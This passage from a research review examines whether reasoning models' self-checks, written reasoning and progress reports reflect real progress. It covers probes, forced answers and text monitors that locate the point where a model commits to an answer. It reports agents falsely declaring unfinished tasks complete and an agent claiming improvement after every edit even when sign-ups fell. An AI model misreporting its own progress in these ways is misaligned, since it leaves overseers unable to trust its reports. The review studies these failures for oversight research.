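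The effect was small. The average score fell by about 0.14 standard deviations with self-critique and 0.15 with verification. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trace with self-critique would score higher than one without it about 46% of the time.

Advani attributes the decline to "pseudo-reflection", text that resembles a review but contains invented justifications. As evidence, he reports that the instruction to verify raised fabrications from 25.2% to 27.9% of all errors and logical leaps from 14.3% to 16.0%, while calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1%. But these shares would have been almost the same if the number of calculation errors had fallen by 16% and nothing else had changed. The lower scores are evidence of harm, but the error types do not show that checking added new mistakes. None of the three models was a reasoning model, so the result may not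 apply to checks that a reasoning model starts by itself.

Larger models have trouble using their own critiques too. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. When an item broke the rules, the model had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the models replaced only the failed items. Among second attempts that failed, 85.4% broke the rules in the same way as before. The figure was 84.7% when the model followed its own step-by-step instructions and 88.8% when it tried again without advice, so the critique did little to prevent the original mistake.

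### Do corrections go with correct answers?

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning behaviours that predict success. They used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces from 15 open models for nine behaviours. They define a behaviour's lift as the accuracy of traces with it minus the accuracy of traces without it.

| Behaviour | Lift, text models | Lift, models that also read images |
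|---|---|---|
| Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 points | +72.2 points |
| Self-correction | +12.4 points | +20.1 points |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 points | +1.0 points |
| Expressing doubt | −13.9 points | −16.1 points |

Reasoning models correct themselves, consider alternatives and express doubt far more often than ordinary chat models, but these behaviours have the lowest lift. The very high figure for well-matched certainty may be inflated. GPT-4o was given the correct answers while labelling, so it may have labelled confident traces as overconfident because their answers were wrong.

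Self-correction looks better when the comparison holds the problem fixed. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, traces with a self-correction were 27 percentage points more accurate than traces without one. Among the text models' traces that contained a detected failure, self-correction was associated with a 39-point higher chance of a correct answer. They stress that these associations do not establish that self-correction caused the success. The label also applies only when a model revises something, so these figures are evidence for corrective checks but provide little evidence about confirmatory ones.

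Many useful corrections happen before the first answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal et al., 2026) mapped how the steps in 1,260 traces depend on one another. The traces averaged 19.1 local checks, which test a step soon after the model writes it, and 6.1 checks of a whole solution. In one local check, a model recounted the atoms in a chemical group and changed its weight from 31 to 45. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. The final correct answer drew on 20% of the corrected steps but only 5% of the originals. Studies that count only the corrections made after the first answer therefore understate what checking contributes.

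### When a check is worth its cost

A smoke alarm test nearly always confirms that the alarm works, and people still have reason to do it. Let e be the probability that a result is wrong, c the probability that a check finds and fixes an error, L the cost of leaving an error in place and k the cost of the check. If checks never damage correct results, a check is worthwhile when

e × c × L > k

Suppose that 10% of results are wrong, and that each check catches 30% of errors and uses 1,000 tokens. Only 3 checks in 100 then correct an error, while the other 97 confirm the existing result. Each corrected error therefore takes 1,000 / (0.10 × 0.30), or about 33,000 tokens, and checking is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than that. Preventing a wrong answer to a practice question may be worth less, while preventing an error in a dosage calculation would be worth far more.

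Kang and colleagues found that letting Qwen3-8B continue past its first answer raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and used 4,524 more tokens per problem. That is about 119,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

Checks can also damage correct results. If d is the probability that a check spoils a right answer, checking changes accuracy by

e × c − (1 − e) × d

*REIN* (2026) trained a model to review its draft answers and withhold unreliable ones. The review corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 correct ones wrong (0.9%), a net gain of 60 correct answers. At these rates, checking raises accuracy only if more than about 7.5% of the drafts are wrong. Below that, it would lower accuracy as well as use extra tokens.

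Qwen3-8B got only 2.6% of the Math500 problems wrong. Stopping its checks lowered its accuracy, so they must have better rates than those in *REIN*. Even so, the calculation shows why checking most on the easiest problems is a poor use of tokens.

### Why repeating the same check adds less

Suppose that of the 10% of results that are wrong, half contain a calculation slip and half come from misreading the problem. Recalculating catches 60% of the slips but none of the misreadings, which gives the overall catch rate of 30%. An undetected error wastes 50,000 tokens, and a check still takes 1,000.

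After one recalculation, 2% of results still contain a slip and 5% are still based on a misreading of the problem. Another recalculation can catch only slips. A different kind of check, such as rereading the problem from scratch, might catch 30% of the remaining errors, including misreadings.

| Check | Results wrong beforehand | Errors caught, as a share of all results | Value per result | Value minus cost |
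|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recalculation | 10% | 3.0% | 1,500 tokens | +500 |
| Second recalculation | 7% | 1.2% | 600 tokens | −400 |
| Different check after one recalculation | 7% | 2.1% | 1,050 tokens | +50 |

The second recalculation takes more effort than it saves. The example may even overstate its benefit, because slips that survive one recalculation could be harder to spot than average. No number of recalculations could bring the error rate below 5%. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves a general version of this limit for critics that share a blind spot.

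*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a real case from ordinary software. Two programs written in different languages agreed on seven published counts from a satellite catalogue, but three of the counts were wrong, one of them too high by a factor of more than four. Both programs used the same table of status codes, which was based on a misreading of the catalogue's documentation. Their agreement confirmed the arithmetic but did not show that they were counting the right things.

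Models that review their own answers can also miss their mistakes. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so the checks failed mostly by approving errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models as reviewers and found that strong solvers were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or models in the same family. Reviewing solutions from other families offered the largest potential gain.

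The method of checking matters even within one model. In *SVSR* (2026), models that checked an answer by solving the problem again leaned heavily towards approving it, while models that tried to derive a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. Solving again was still more accurate overall, so looking for a contradiction makes sense as an additional check rather than a replacement.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews of different kinds found 56.7% of the errors that researchers planted in code and documents, compared with 42.7% for two of the same kind. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, using one of the better combinations of runs, so the true advantage may be smaller than 14 points.

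## Does the model's internal state move along with its text?

Kang and colleagues compared the answers models write down, so their method can't show whether a model had settled on an answer before writing it. Other researchers look for the commitment point, the step after which the model's answer no longer changes. If that point comes early, the text after it doesn't change the answer, even if it reads as if the model were still looking for one.

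### How researchers locate the commitment point

In the simplest method, researchers take a finished trace and force an answer after every sentence by closing the reasoning and adding a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They then find the last point where the answer changes.

A forced answer doesn't show how strongly the model favours it, so researchers also measure the probability the model gives to the answer at each cut. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. They can then look for the step where the probability jumps or passes a threshold.

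Both methods require extra computation at every cut. A probe avoids this by using activations that the model produces anyway. Researchers collect many traces, label each with its final answer, and train the probe to predict that label from the activations up to some random point. On a new trace, the probe gives a probability for each possible answer after every step.

These methods can place the commitment point differently. In an invented example, a model writes five sentences about a multiple-choice question and then answers C.

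| Sentences written | Leading answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.35 |
| 1 | C | 0.38 |
| 2 | C | 0.42 |
| 3 | C | 0.90 |
| 4 | C | 0.93 |
| 5 | C | 0.96 |

The model's answer last changes at sentence 1. The probability of that answer rises most at sentence 3 and passes 95% only at sentence 5. If every sentence after the last change of answer counted as redundant, four of the five sentences would be redundant, even though sentence 3 turned a weak preference into near certainty.

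### Early commitment on easy questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers, probes and a text monitor as ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from partial traces. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text and had to predict the model's final answer or reply that it was too early to tell. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

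The probe's accuracy depended heavily on its design. A probe that read a single token's activations correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux 31.9% of the time, close to chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the trace so far, was right 88.0% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, so the successful probe was not simply solving the questions itself.

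On the recall questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so a sizeable mismatch remained even on the harder science questions.

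Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the contrast. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout the trace, the probe assigned the eventual answer a probability above 90%. On a question about Python 3, the probe's top prediction was at first the answer that would be right in Python 2. The trace began discussing the difference between the versions at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed around the same time.

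The gap shows that the answer was available in the activations before a reader could find it in the text. Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to solve the question and to make no prediction until the text leaned towards an option, so a trace that covers every option before stating a preference would produce a gap even if nothing in it was misleading. They call reasoning like the first trace "performative", which suggests a show put on for the reader and is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

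### How much text follows the commitment point?

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability p_i of the leading answer after each sentence i. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. The sentence with the largest increase, p_i − p_(i−1), marks what they call the commitment boundary.

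Every trace has a largest increase, so its size is more informative than its presence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that a single sentence often determines the answer. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Before the boundary, models sometimes had high confidence in other answers and then dropped them. On Math500, traces with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

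Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces and then forcing an answer. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer.

That conclusion is too strong. When the researchers altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model draws on the later text when it answers. The comparison was also uneven, because for the early alterations they removed the rest of the trace, where the model might have caught the mistake. Zhou and colleagues had found that models recover from a planted error far more often when they can continue reasoning than when they are forced to answer immediately.

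Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning on four kinds of task. To filter out brief flips, they counted a new answer only if it lasted for several sentences. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries and that the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. These averages varied widely between tasks.

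| Task for Qwen3-4B | Traces in which the answer changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 867 (43%) |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 76.5% | 1,193 (52%) |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 (45%) |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 856 (57%) |

So the model usually changed its answer at least once on numerical problems. If an answer never changes, the whole trace comes after the commitment point, so the share of tokens after that point should be close to 100% for choosing a tool. The reported share is 57%, which implies that the token averages leave out traces without a change. The tool figure would then rest on about a dozen traces.

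An answer that never changes may also start as a weak preference that the reasoning strengthens. Models do not always reach an answer early, either. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models that were stopped after their first reasoning step gave the correct answer in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right.

The studies disagree about what determines the commitment point. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. The choice of problems may explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy questions, where *Reasoning Theater* found early commitment.

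### Stopping at the commitment point

If a probe can detect during a run that the model has committed to an answer, software can end the reasoning there. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. Their results at specific confidence thresholds show the loss in accuracy more clearly.

| Study | Questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
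|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, stopping at 95% confidence | MMLU-Redux | 68% | 97% |
| Boppana and colleagues, stopping at 80% confidence | GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% |
| Scalena and colleagues | Math500 | 26% | 98% |
| Scalena and colleagues | ZebraLogic puzzles | 6% | 89% |

A model that keeps 97% of its accuracy can still make many more mistakes. If it originally got 90% of questions right, it would fall to about 87%, and its errors would rise by more than a quarter. The worst result was on the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. Scalena and colleagues trained their probe on Math500, which doesn't contain such puzzles.

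### Can backtracking be informative if most checks change nothing?

Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of the checks they examined confirmed the existing answer. Yet Boppana and colleagues report that turning points, such as backtracking and sudden realisations, occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. It seems odd that checks would cluster where the model's preference is changing if they so rarely change the answer.

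Both findings can be true, because Kang and colleagues counted checks while Boppana and colleagues compared traces. Suppose a model writes 100 traces on easy questions, with one check in each, and 100 on hard questions, with three in each. None of the checks on easy questions change the answer, and 20 of the checks on hard questions do. Then 380 of the 400 checks, or 95%, are confirmatory. But the traces on hard questions contain 75% of all checks and every check that changes an answer. A check can therefore be a sign that the model is uncertain even though it is unlikely to change the answer.

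The studies also counted different things. Boppana and colleagues told their monitor to flag only genuine changes of course, so it may not have counted many of the routine rechecks common in mathematics traces.

Their figures support a weaker claim than "almost exclusively". They classed a DeepSeek-R1 trace as highly confident if the probe started at 90% or above and never fell below that. On recall questions, 215 of 522 traces met this criterion. These traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Since the overall rate was 0.038, the less confident traces must have contained about 72% of all steps and 85% of the turning points. If confidence had made no difference, they would have contained 72% of the turning points.

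Turning points in the text also don't reliably show when the model's preference changed. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's output as at other times. This did not hold on the science questions, and gpt-oss-120b showed a different pattern. The results also depended on how many steps Boppana and colleagues included.

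### Commitment to a token or to a solution?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed to the correct answer once the probability of that answer's token exceeded 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

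Of the 168,302 mismatches they detected, 58.0% were what they call "confabulated steps", in which the answer's probability barely changed. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had committed to an answer. As evidence, they report that the answer never changed during such a step in any of 314 traces. But a step counts as confabulated only if the probability changes by less than 0.02, so a step that changed the answer would almost certainly be excluded.

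A text-replacement test provides better evidence. When the researchers swapped the text of a confabulated step for text from another trace, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for a neighbouring step. They also cut traces at confabulated steps and nearby ones. Cutting at the confabulated step gave better results on several simpler tasks but made no difference on Math500 or GPQA-Diamond. For these cuts, they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable, which favours confabulated steps in the comparison.

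One example shows how the method can misplace the moment of discovery. To find a minimum value, Qwen2.5-14B wrote:

(a + b + c + d)(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ≥ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16

At this key step, the lens still gave the correct answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16. Li and colleagues warn that the lens may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

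A probe can also pick up a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on the token just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in an artificial puzzle. With the model's reasoning mode off, the probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

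This does not overturn the results on recall questions. When Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and gave the probe the whole trace so far, the probe decoded the final answer on MMLU questions much better than the next candidate. They changed the model, task and probe at the same time, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

Probes that read the end of a trace have a related problem, because the activations may contain information copied from the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes predicted a model's decision no better than a text-only baseline for the first three-quarters of its reasoning. Their score then rose from at most 0.68 to 0.976 at the end (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

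### Do activations mark useless repetition?

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations reveal repetition as it happens. They split traces at paragraph breaks and labelled a paragraph "word salad" if a text-comparison model rated it almost identical to an earlier one. Under greedy decoding on GPQA-Diamond, these paragraphs contained 57% to 63% of the tokens that three distilled DeepSeek models produced.

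A simple classifier that read the activations at each paragraph break could detect repetition. For the 7B model, its accuracy on four sets of problems was 90% to 94% under greedy decoding and 78% to 94% at a temperature of 0.6. Unlike the early-warning method of Duan and colleagues, the classifier detects repetition only after it has begun.

The training labels are less reliable at the higher temperature. Xie and colleagues labelled everything after the start of a run of repetition as useless, because they found that models rarely escape such runs. This is a fair approximation for greedy decoding, where 82% to 98% of the 7B model's later paragraphs were repeats. At a temperature of 0.6, only 22% were repeats on Math500 and 14% on AIME 2025, so many paragraphs labelled useless may have contained new reasoning.

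When the classifier flagged two paragraphs in a row, the software cut the trace and prompted the model to finish. On GPQA-Diamond, this shortened the 7B model's output by 54% under greedy decoding and lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 42.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, it shortened the output by 14% without lowering accuracy.

Xie and colleagues describe the models as "self-aware" when they are stuck, but the experiment only shows that the activations differ during repetition. When a model copies a paragraph, it attends to the earlier copy and gives nearly all the probability to one next token, and those differences could be enough for a classifier to detect the repetition. The result could hold even if the models don't represent the repetition as useless, and they went on repeating themselves.

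### Information that the model may not use

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model might not use it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on addition, where the carries are known exactly. Probes could read the carries from the activations of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Dalton then swapped activations between pairs of sums that differed in the carry into one column. If the model relied on the swapped information, only the digit in that column should have changed, by one. This happened in none of the 64 test pairs. A more flexible method, which learned what to swap, succeeded in at most 12.5%. The swaps may have missed the right place, so the model could still be using the carries in some other form.

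Some decisions do respond to such interventions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. These results fit Datta and colleagues' finding that the choice of tool almost never changed during reasoning.

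Li and colleagues also tried to remove the answer from the activations. In one model, this changed whether the answer was correct in 11 of 20 planning problems, but it had little or no effect on GPQA-Diamond. The planning result is hard to interpret because the intervention sometimes made the model repeat fragments of the answer word, and a response garbled this way also counts as a change.

### Settling on a wrong answer, or on none

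A model's commitment to an answer does not indicate that the answer is correct. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. In 33.8% of these errors, the model's wrong answer was already its top choice by the midpoint of the reasoning and remained so.

Early confidence may even be a warning sign. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) forced answers at eleven points in each trace and had another model look for logical flaws. On commonsense questions, traces in which confidence rose steadily averaged 0.17 flaws, compared with 0.47 in the others. The gap was proportionally much smaller on GPQA, where the averages were 2.50 and 2.78. Gai and colleagues call the traces without a steady rise "prematurely confident", but these could also include traces in which confidence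 fluctuated.

Stalls that occur before the model commits to an answer are harder to find with these methods. Until it commits, its forced answers are unstable or improbable, whether it is working through a necessary derivation or repeating failed attempts. The studies' choice of traces makes this worse. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning made the correct answer much more probable, which excludes searches that make no progress. Dalton focused on traces that ended naturally, although Olmo-3 often failed to stop on six-digit sums.

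Two other approaches address this earlier stage. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains probes on the success rates of rollouts to find where a failing trace becomes unrecoverable. These probes estimate the chance of success, P_t, rather than the answer the model favours. *UPAIR* (2026) tracks the model's uncertainty together with how much its activations change from step to step. But activations can change without progress, as they might when a model tries one hopeless combination after another in Countdown.

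## Can a model say how far it has got, or that it is stuck?

Asking the model for a progress report is simpler than using probes or forced answers. Researchers have asked for percentages on single problems and for stage labels on longer agent tasks. The reports can be accurate, but they often track something other than progress. None of these experiments has shown a model reliably detecting that it is stuck.

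### How well can a model estimate its position in a trace?

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' position probes did much worse on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, the limit of their training data. The best probe, which read the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, fell from 35.9% to 21.2% accuracy. The best probe for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 30.7% to 13.1%. On long traces, the DeepScaleR probe was off by 2.95 tenths on average, which is worse than the 2.5 from always guessing a tenth near the middle.

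The team also trained three small models to print a percentage while they reason. They split mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 into short segments and inserted the percentage of the text completed so far after each one. In one version, they hid some of the earlier percentages so that the model could not simply continue the sequence. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B had a mean error of about 16 percentage points (0.161) on three sets of mathematics problems.

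A progress bar stuck at 50% would have a mean error of 25 points if the reports were spread evenly over the trace. Dividing the tokens written so far by the average length for the same set of problems gives an error of about 24 points. Qwen3-4B had a lower error than both, so it learned something beyond typical length. But each new report added little to the one before it. Extrapolating from the previous percentage, using only the tokens written since, gave an error of 16.8 points, compared with 16.2 for the new report. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had an error of 28 points, worse than the stuck bar.

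Chance explains only a small part of the error. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled eight continuations from the same point in the original Qwen3-4B's traces on Math500, and the positions implied by those continuations differed from their average by 2.7 points.

The results on logic puzzles show most clearly that the percentages measure roughly how close the model is to the end of its output, rather than to a correct answer. Qwen3-4B solved only 1.8% of the puzzles, but the error in its estimates was 15.7 points, slightly lower than in mathematics. A rule that divided the number of tokens so far by the median length for that type of puzzle did better, with an error of 6.1 points.

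### What would a progress bar show during a loop?

These percentages measure position, the share of the final text that the model has written. Position and progress rise together when a model works steadily towards an answer, but when it is stuck in a loop, position keeps rising and progress does not.

In an invented example, a model does useful work for 8,000 tokens and needs another 2,000 to finish. Instead, it repeats itself until it reaches a limit of 32,000 tokens.

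| Tokens written | Position in the final trace | Bar that assumes 10,000 tokens in total | Bar that always expects 2,000 more tokens | Useful work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 25% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 80% |

The work stops at 80%, but every other column ends at or near 100%. Even a perfect forecast of position would climb throughout the loop, because each repetition brings the model closer to its token limit. The forecast's one useful signal would be a drop from 80% to 25% once the loop had become unavoidable, because the expected length of the trace would jump from 10,000 tokens to 32,000.

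The progress bars that Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained sometimes moved backwards, but the team did not check whether these drops coincided with loops or other stalls. The bars' errors on mathematics problems grew with the length of the trace, so the bars are likely to be least accurate on long traces, where a warning would be most useful.

### Can agents report the stage of a task?

An agent's task often has stages that a program can check, so the agent can report its progress by stage rather than by length of text. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents report these stages correctly. In 13 of the 17 agent frameworks they surveyed, the software relies on a signal from the model to decide whether to continue. In one test run, an agent had to raise a connection's speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the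 agent declared the task done and the software stopped.

Wang and colleagues used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, for example with a phone that can't send picture messages. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

- **Needs information:** the agent is still gathering information.
- **Ready:** the agent is about to act, but nothing has changed yet.
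- **In progress:** something has changed, but the task is not finished.
- **Completed:** nothing remains to be done.

A program found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the environment's state. The state is the same in the first two stages, so either tag counted as correct before the first action.

Eleven models attempted all the telecom tasks, and four of them usually left out the tag. The table gives the share of correct tags for five of the other seven.

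| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from a second, more lenient analysis. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in a data format that the original checking program rejected, so under the original rules it scored 0% at every stage, even when its reports were correct.

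### Why do older models understate their progress?

Five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, were worst at tagging their progress in the middle of the task. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong mid-task tags placed the model at a stage before its first action. The rest marked the task complete too early. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, these false completion tags occurred at roughly 8% to 17% of all mid-task checkpoints.

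The errors also persisted. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 each got every mid-task checkpoint wrong in 67% of the conversations that had at least two. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 21.7% in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch to 7.3% in the last fifth.

Some of these errors may come from ambiguous tag definitions. Suppose an agent has repaired one of a phone's two faults and asks the customer a question about the other. Two of the four definitions fit, because the agent is still gathering information but something has also changed. The scoring rules count "in progress" as correct. Conversations in which every mid-task tag was wrong were concentrated in tasks with several faults, where this ambiguity would matter most. GPT-6 Astra's perfect mid-task score shows that a model can still work out the intended meaning.

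### Are newer models too cautious at the end?

GPT-6 Astra recognised that the task was complete at only 65 of 135 checkpoints at or after completion. Two situations account for most of its 70 errors. In 18 cases, the correct outcome was a transfer to a human, and the model may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. In another 42, the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was fixed, judging by a search for words such as "works" or "thanks". At the other 75 checkpoints, it was right 87% of the time.

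Waiting for confirmation is sensible if the agent can't tell whether a repair has worked. The benchmark reads the phone's state directly, so it may register success before the agent has any evidence of it. Counting these reports as errors fits the tag's definition, but many of them reflect reasonable caution rather than confusion about the task.

Even perfect stage tags would not reveal most stalls. If an agent repairs one fault and then makes the same failed attempt to repair a second one 50 times, "in progress" is the correct tag every time, even though the agent is getting no closer to finishing.

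### Does the model know the stage but fail to report it?

Real conversations reach stages at different times and in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore built a controlled test, StageIF, with 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In one, a user wants to move a meeting to Friday and notify the participants. The script supplies the conversation up to a fixed point, such as just after the meeting has been moved, and the model writes the next turn. Each scenario has four points where the model should give a stage report and a fifth where it should call a tool without reporting.

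Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported their progress correctly more often once the task was finished than at earlier stages, by 29 to 89 percentage points. For the seventh, GPT-5.5, the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. One Qwen model reported correctly 83.5% of the time while waiting for information and 66.2% of the time at the end, but never when it was ready to act or had finished only one step.

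In this test, models rarely named the wrong stage. More often, they left out the tag or called the next tool without reporting first. In the meeting example, a model might notify the participants immediately, which would advance the user's task but leave the software without the report it needs.

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Giving the model the correct stage.** Even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, this closed at most a sixth of the gap in the six models with a clear gap.
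- **Replacing the four tags with one that never changes.** This did not generally close the gap either, although the model no longer had to choose a stage.
- **Adding a reminder at the end of the prompt.** The largest gain was 9.3 points. Models left out fewer tags, but they called a tool too early about as often as before.
- **Turning reasoning on.** In four models, accuracy before completion changed by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, while the gaps were 52 to 88 points.

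Giving the models the correct stage helped so little that trouble working it out can't be the main cause of the gap in StageIF. The models mostly failed to stop and report when they could act instead. In τ²-bench, by contrast, the older models usually supplied a tag but chose the wrong one.

When asked separately what stage a task had reached, models chose correctly in 98.1% of 2,654 cases in which the agent was still waiting for information. The correct answer was the same every time, so the test does not show that they could tell the stages apart. Wang and colleagues also put the question to six models that had wrongly reported an unfinished task as completed, and all 820 answers repeated the mistake. Removing the earlier false tag from the conversation barely helped, so the models were not merely staying consistent with what they had written.

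### What happens when the agent cannot continue?

An agent without the tool for its next step should report that the task is unfinished. Wang and colleagues tested this in StageIF. After the first step, they removed the tool for the second step and added a field where they wrote that another system would handle it. The second step still had not happened, so the correct stage remained "in progress". Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%.

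The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. That would be reasonable when another system has taken over, although the instructions defined the tag by the task as a whole. In a follow-up with eight models, Wang and colleagues tested removing the tool and reassigning the work separately, and each change made false completion more common. A missing tool alone doesn't suggest that anyone else will finish the task, so the change of responsibility can't explain the whole effect.

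These results matter for stalls because an agent often stalls when it has no useful action left. If it reported completion at that point, anyone who relied on the tag would miss the stall.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of controlling an agent in a simulated environment. When the software depended on stage tags, agents finished 40.8% of tasks. The software ended 22.7% of runs because a tag was missing and 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. When the software handed control back to the user whenever the agent replied without calling a tool, agents finished 53.8%. The highest rate was 81.1%, in a setup where the software itself tracked the state of the task and told the agent to continue with default values if necessary. The prompts also differed between these setups, so the improvement can't be credited to the source of the stage information alone.

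### Can an agent tell whether its own changes help?

On some tasks, an agent can keep making changes indefinitely, and what matters is whether each one is an improvement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a website and told it to increase the number of sign-ups. In each cycle, the agent edited the site, and a simulator it could not access calculated how many visitors would sign up.

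In each of the experiment's 54 cycles, the agent claimed that its change would increase sign-ups. In 56% of the cycles, sign-ups stayed the same or fell. Because the agent always made the same claim, nobody could use it to tell good changes from bad ones.

Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. Each had three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

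| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that did not help | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's judgement | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the software kept a change only if the simulator's count rose.

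In one of the runs that relied on the agent's claims, a stall followed real progress. In the first three cycles, the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other customers, an email box and a testimonial. Each addition was plausible, but together they reduced sign-ups to 91. The agent described its work in equally positive terms throughout.

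The stronger model had the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and its instructions included a warning that decorative additions could make the page too heavy. It still accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. It could not determine from the files how the simulated visitors would respond.

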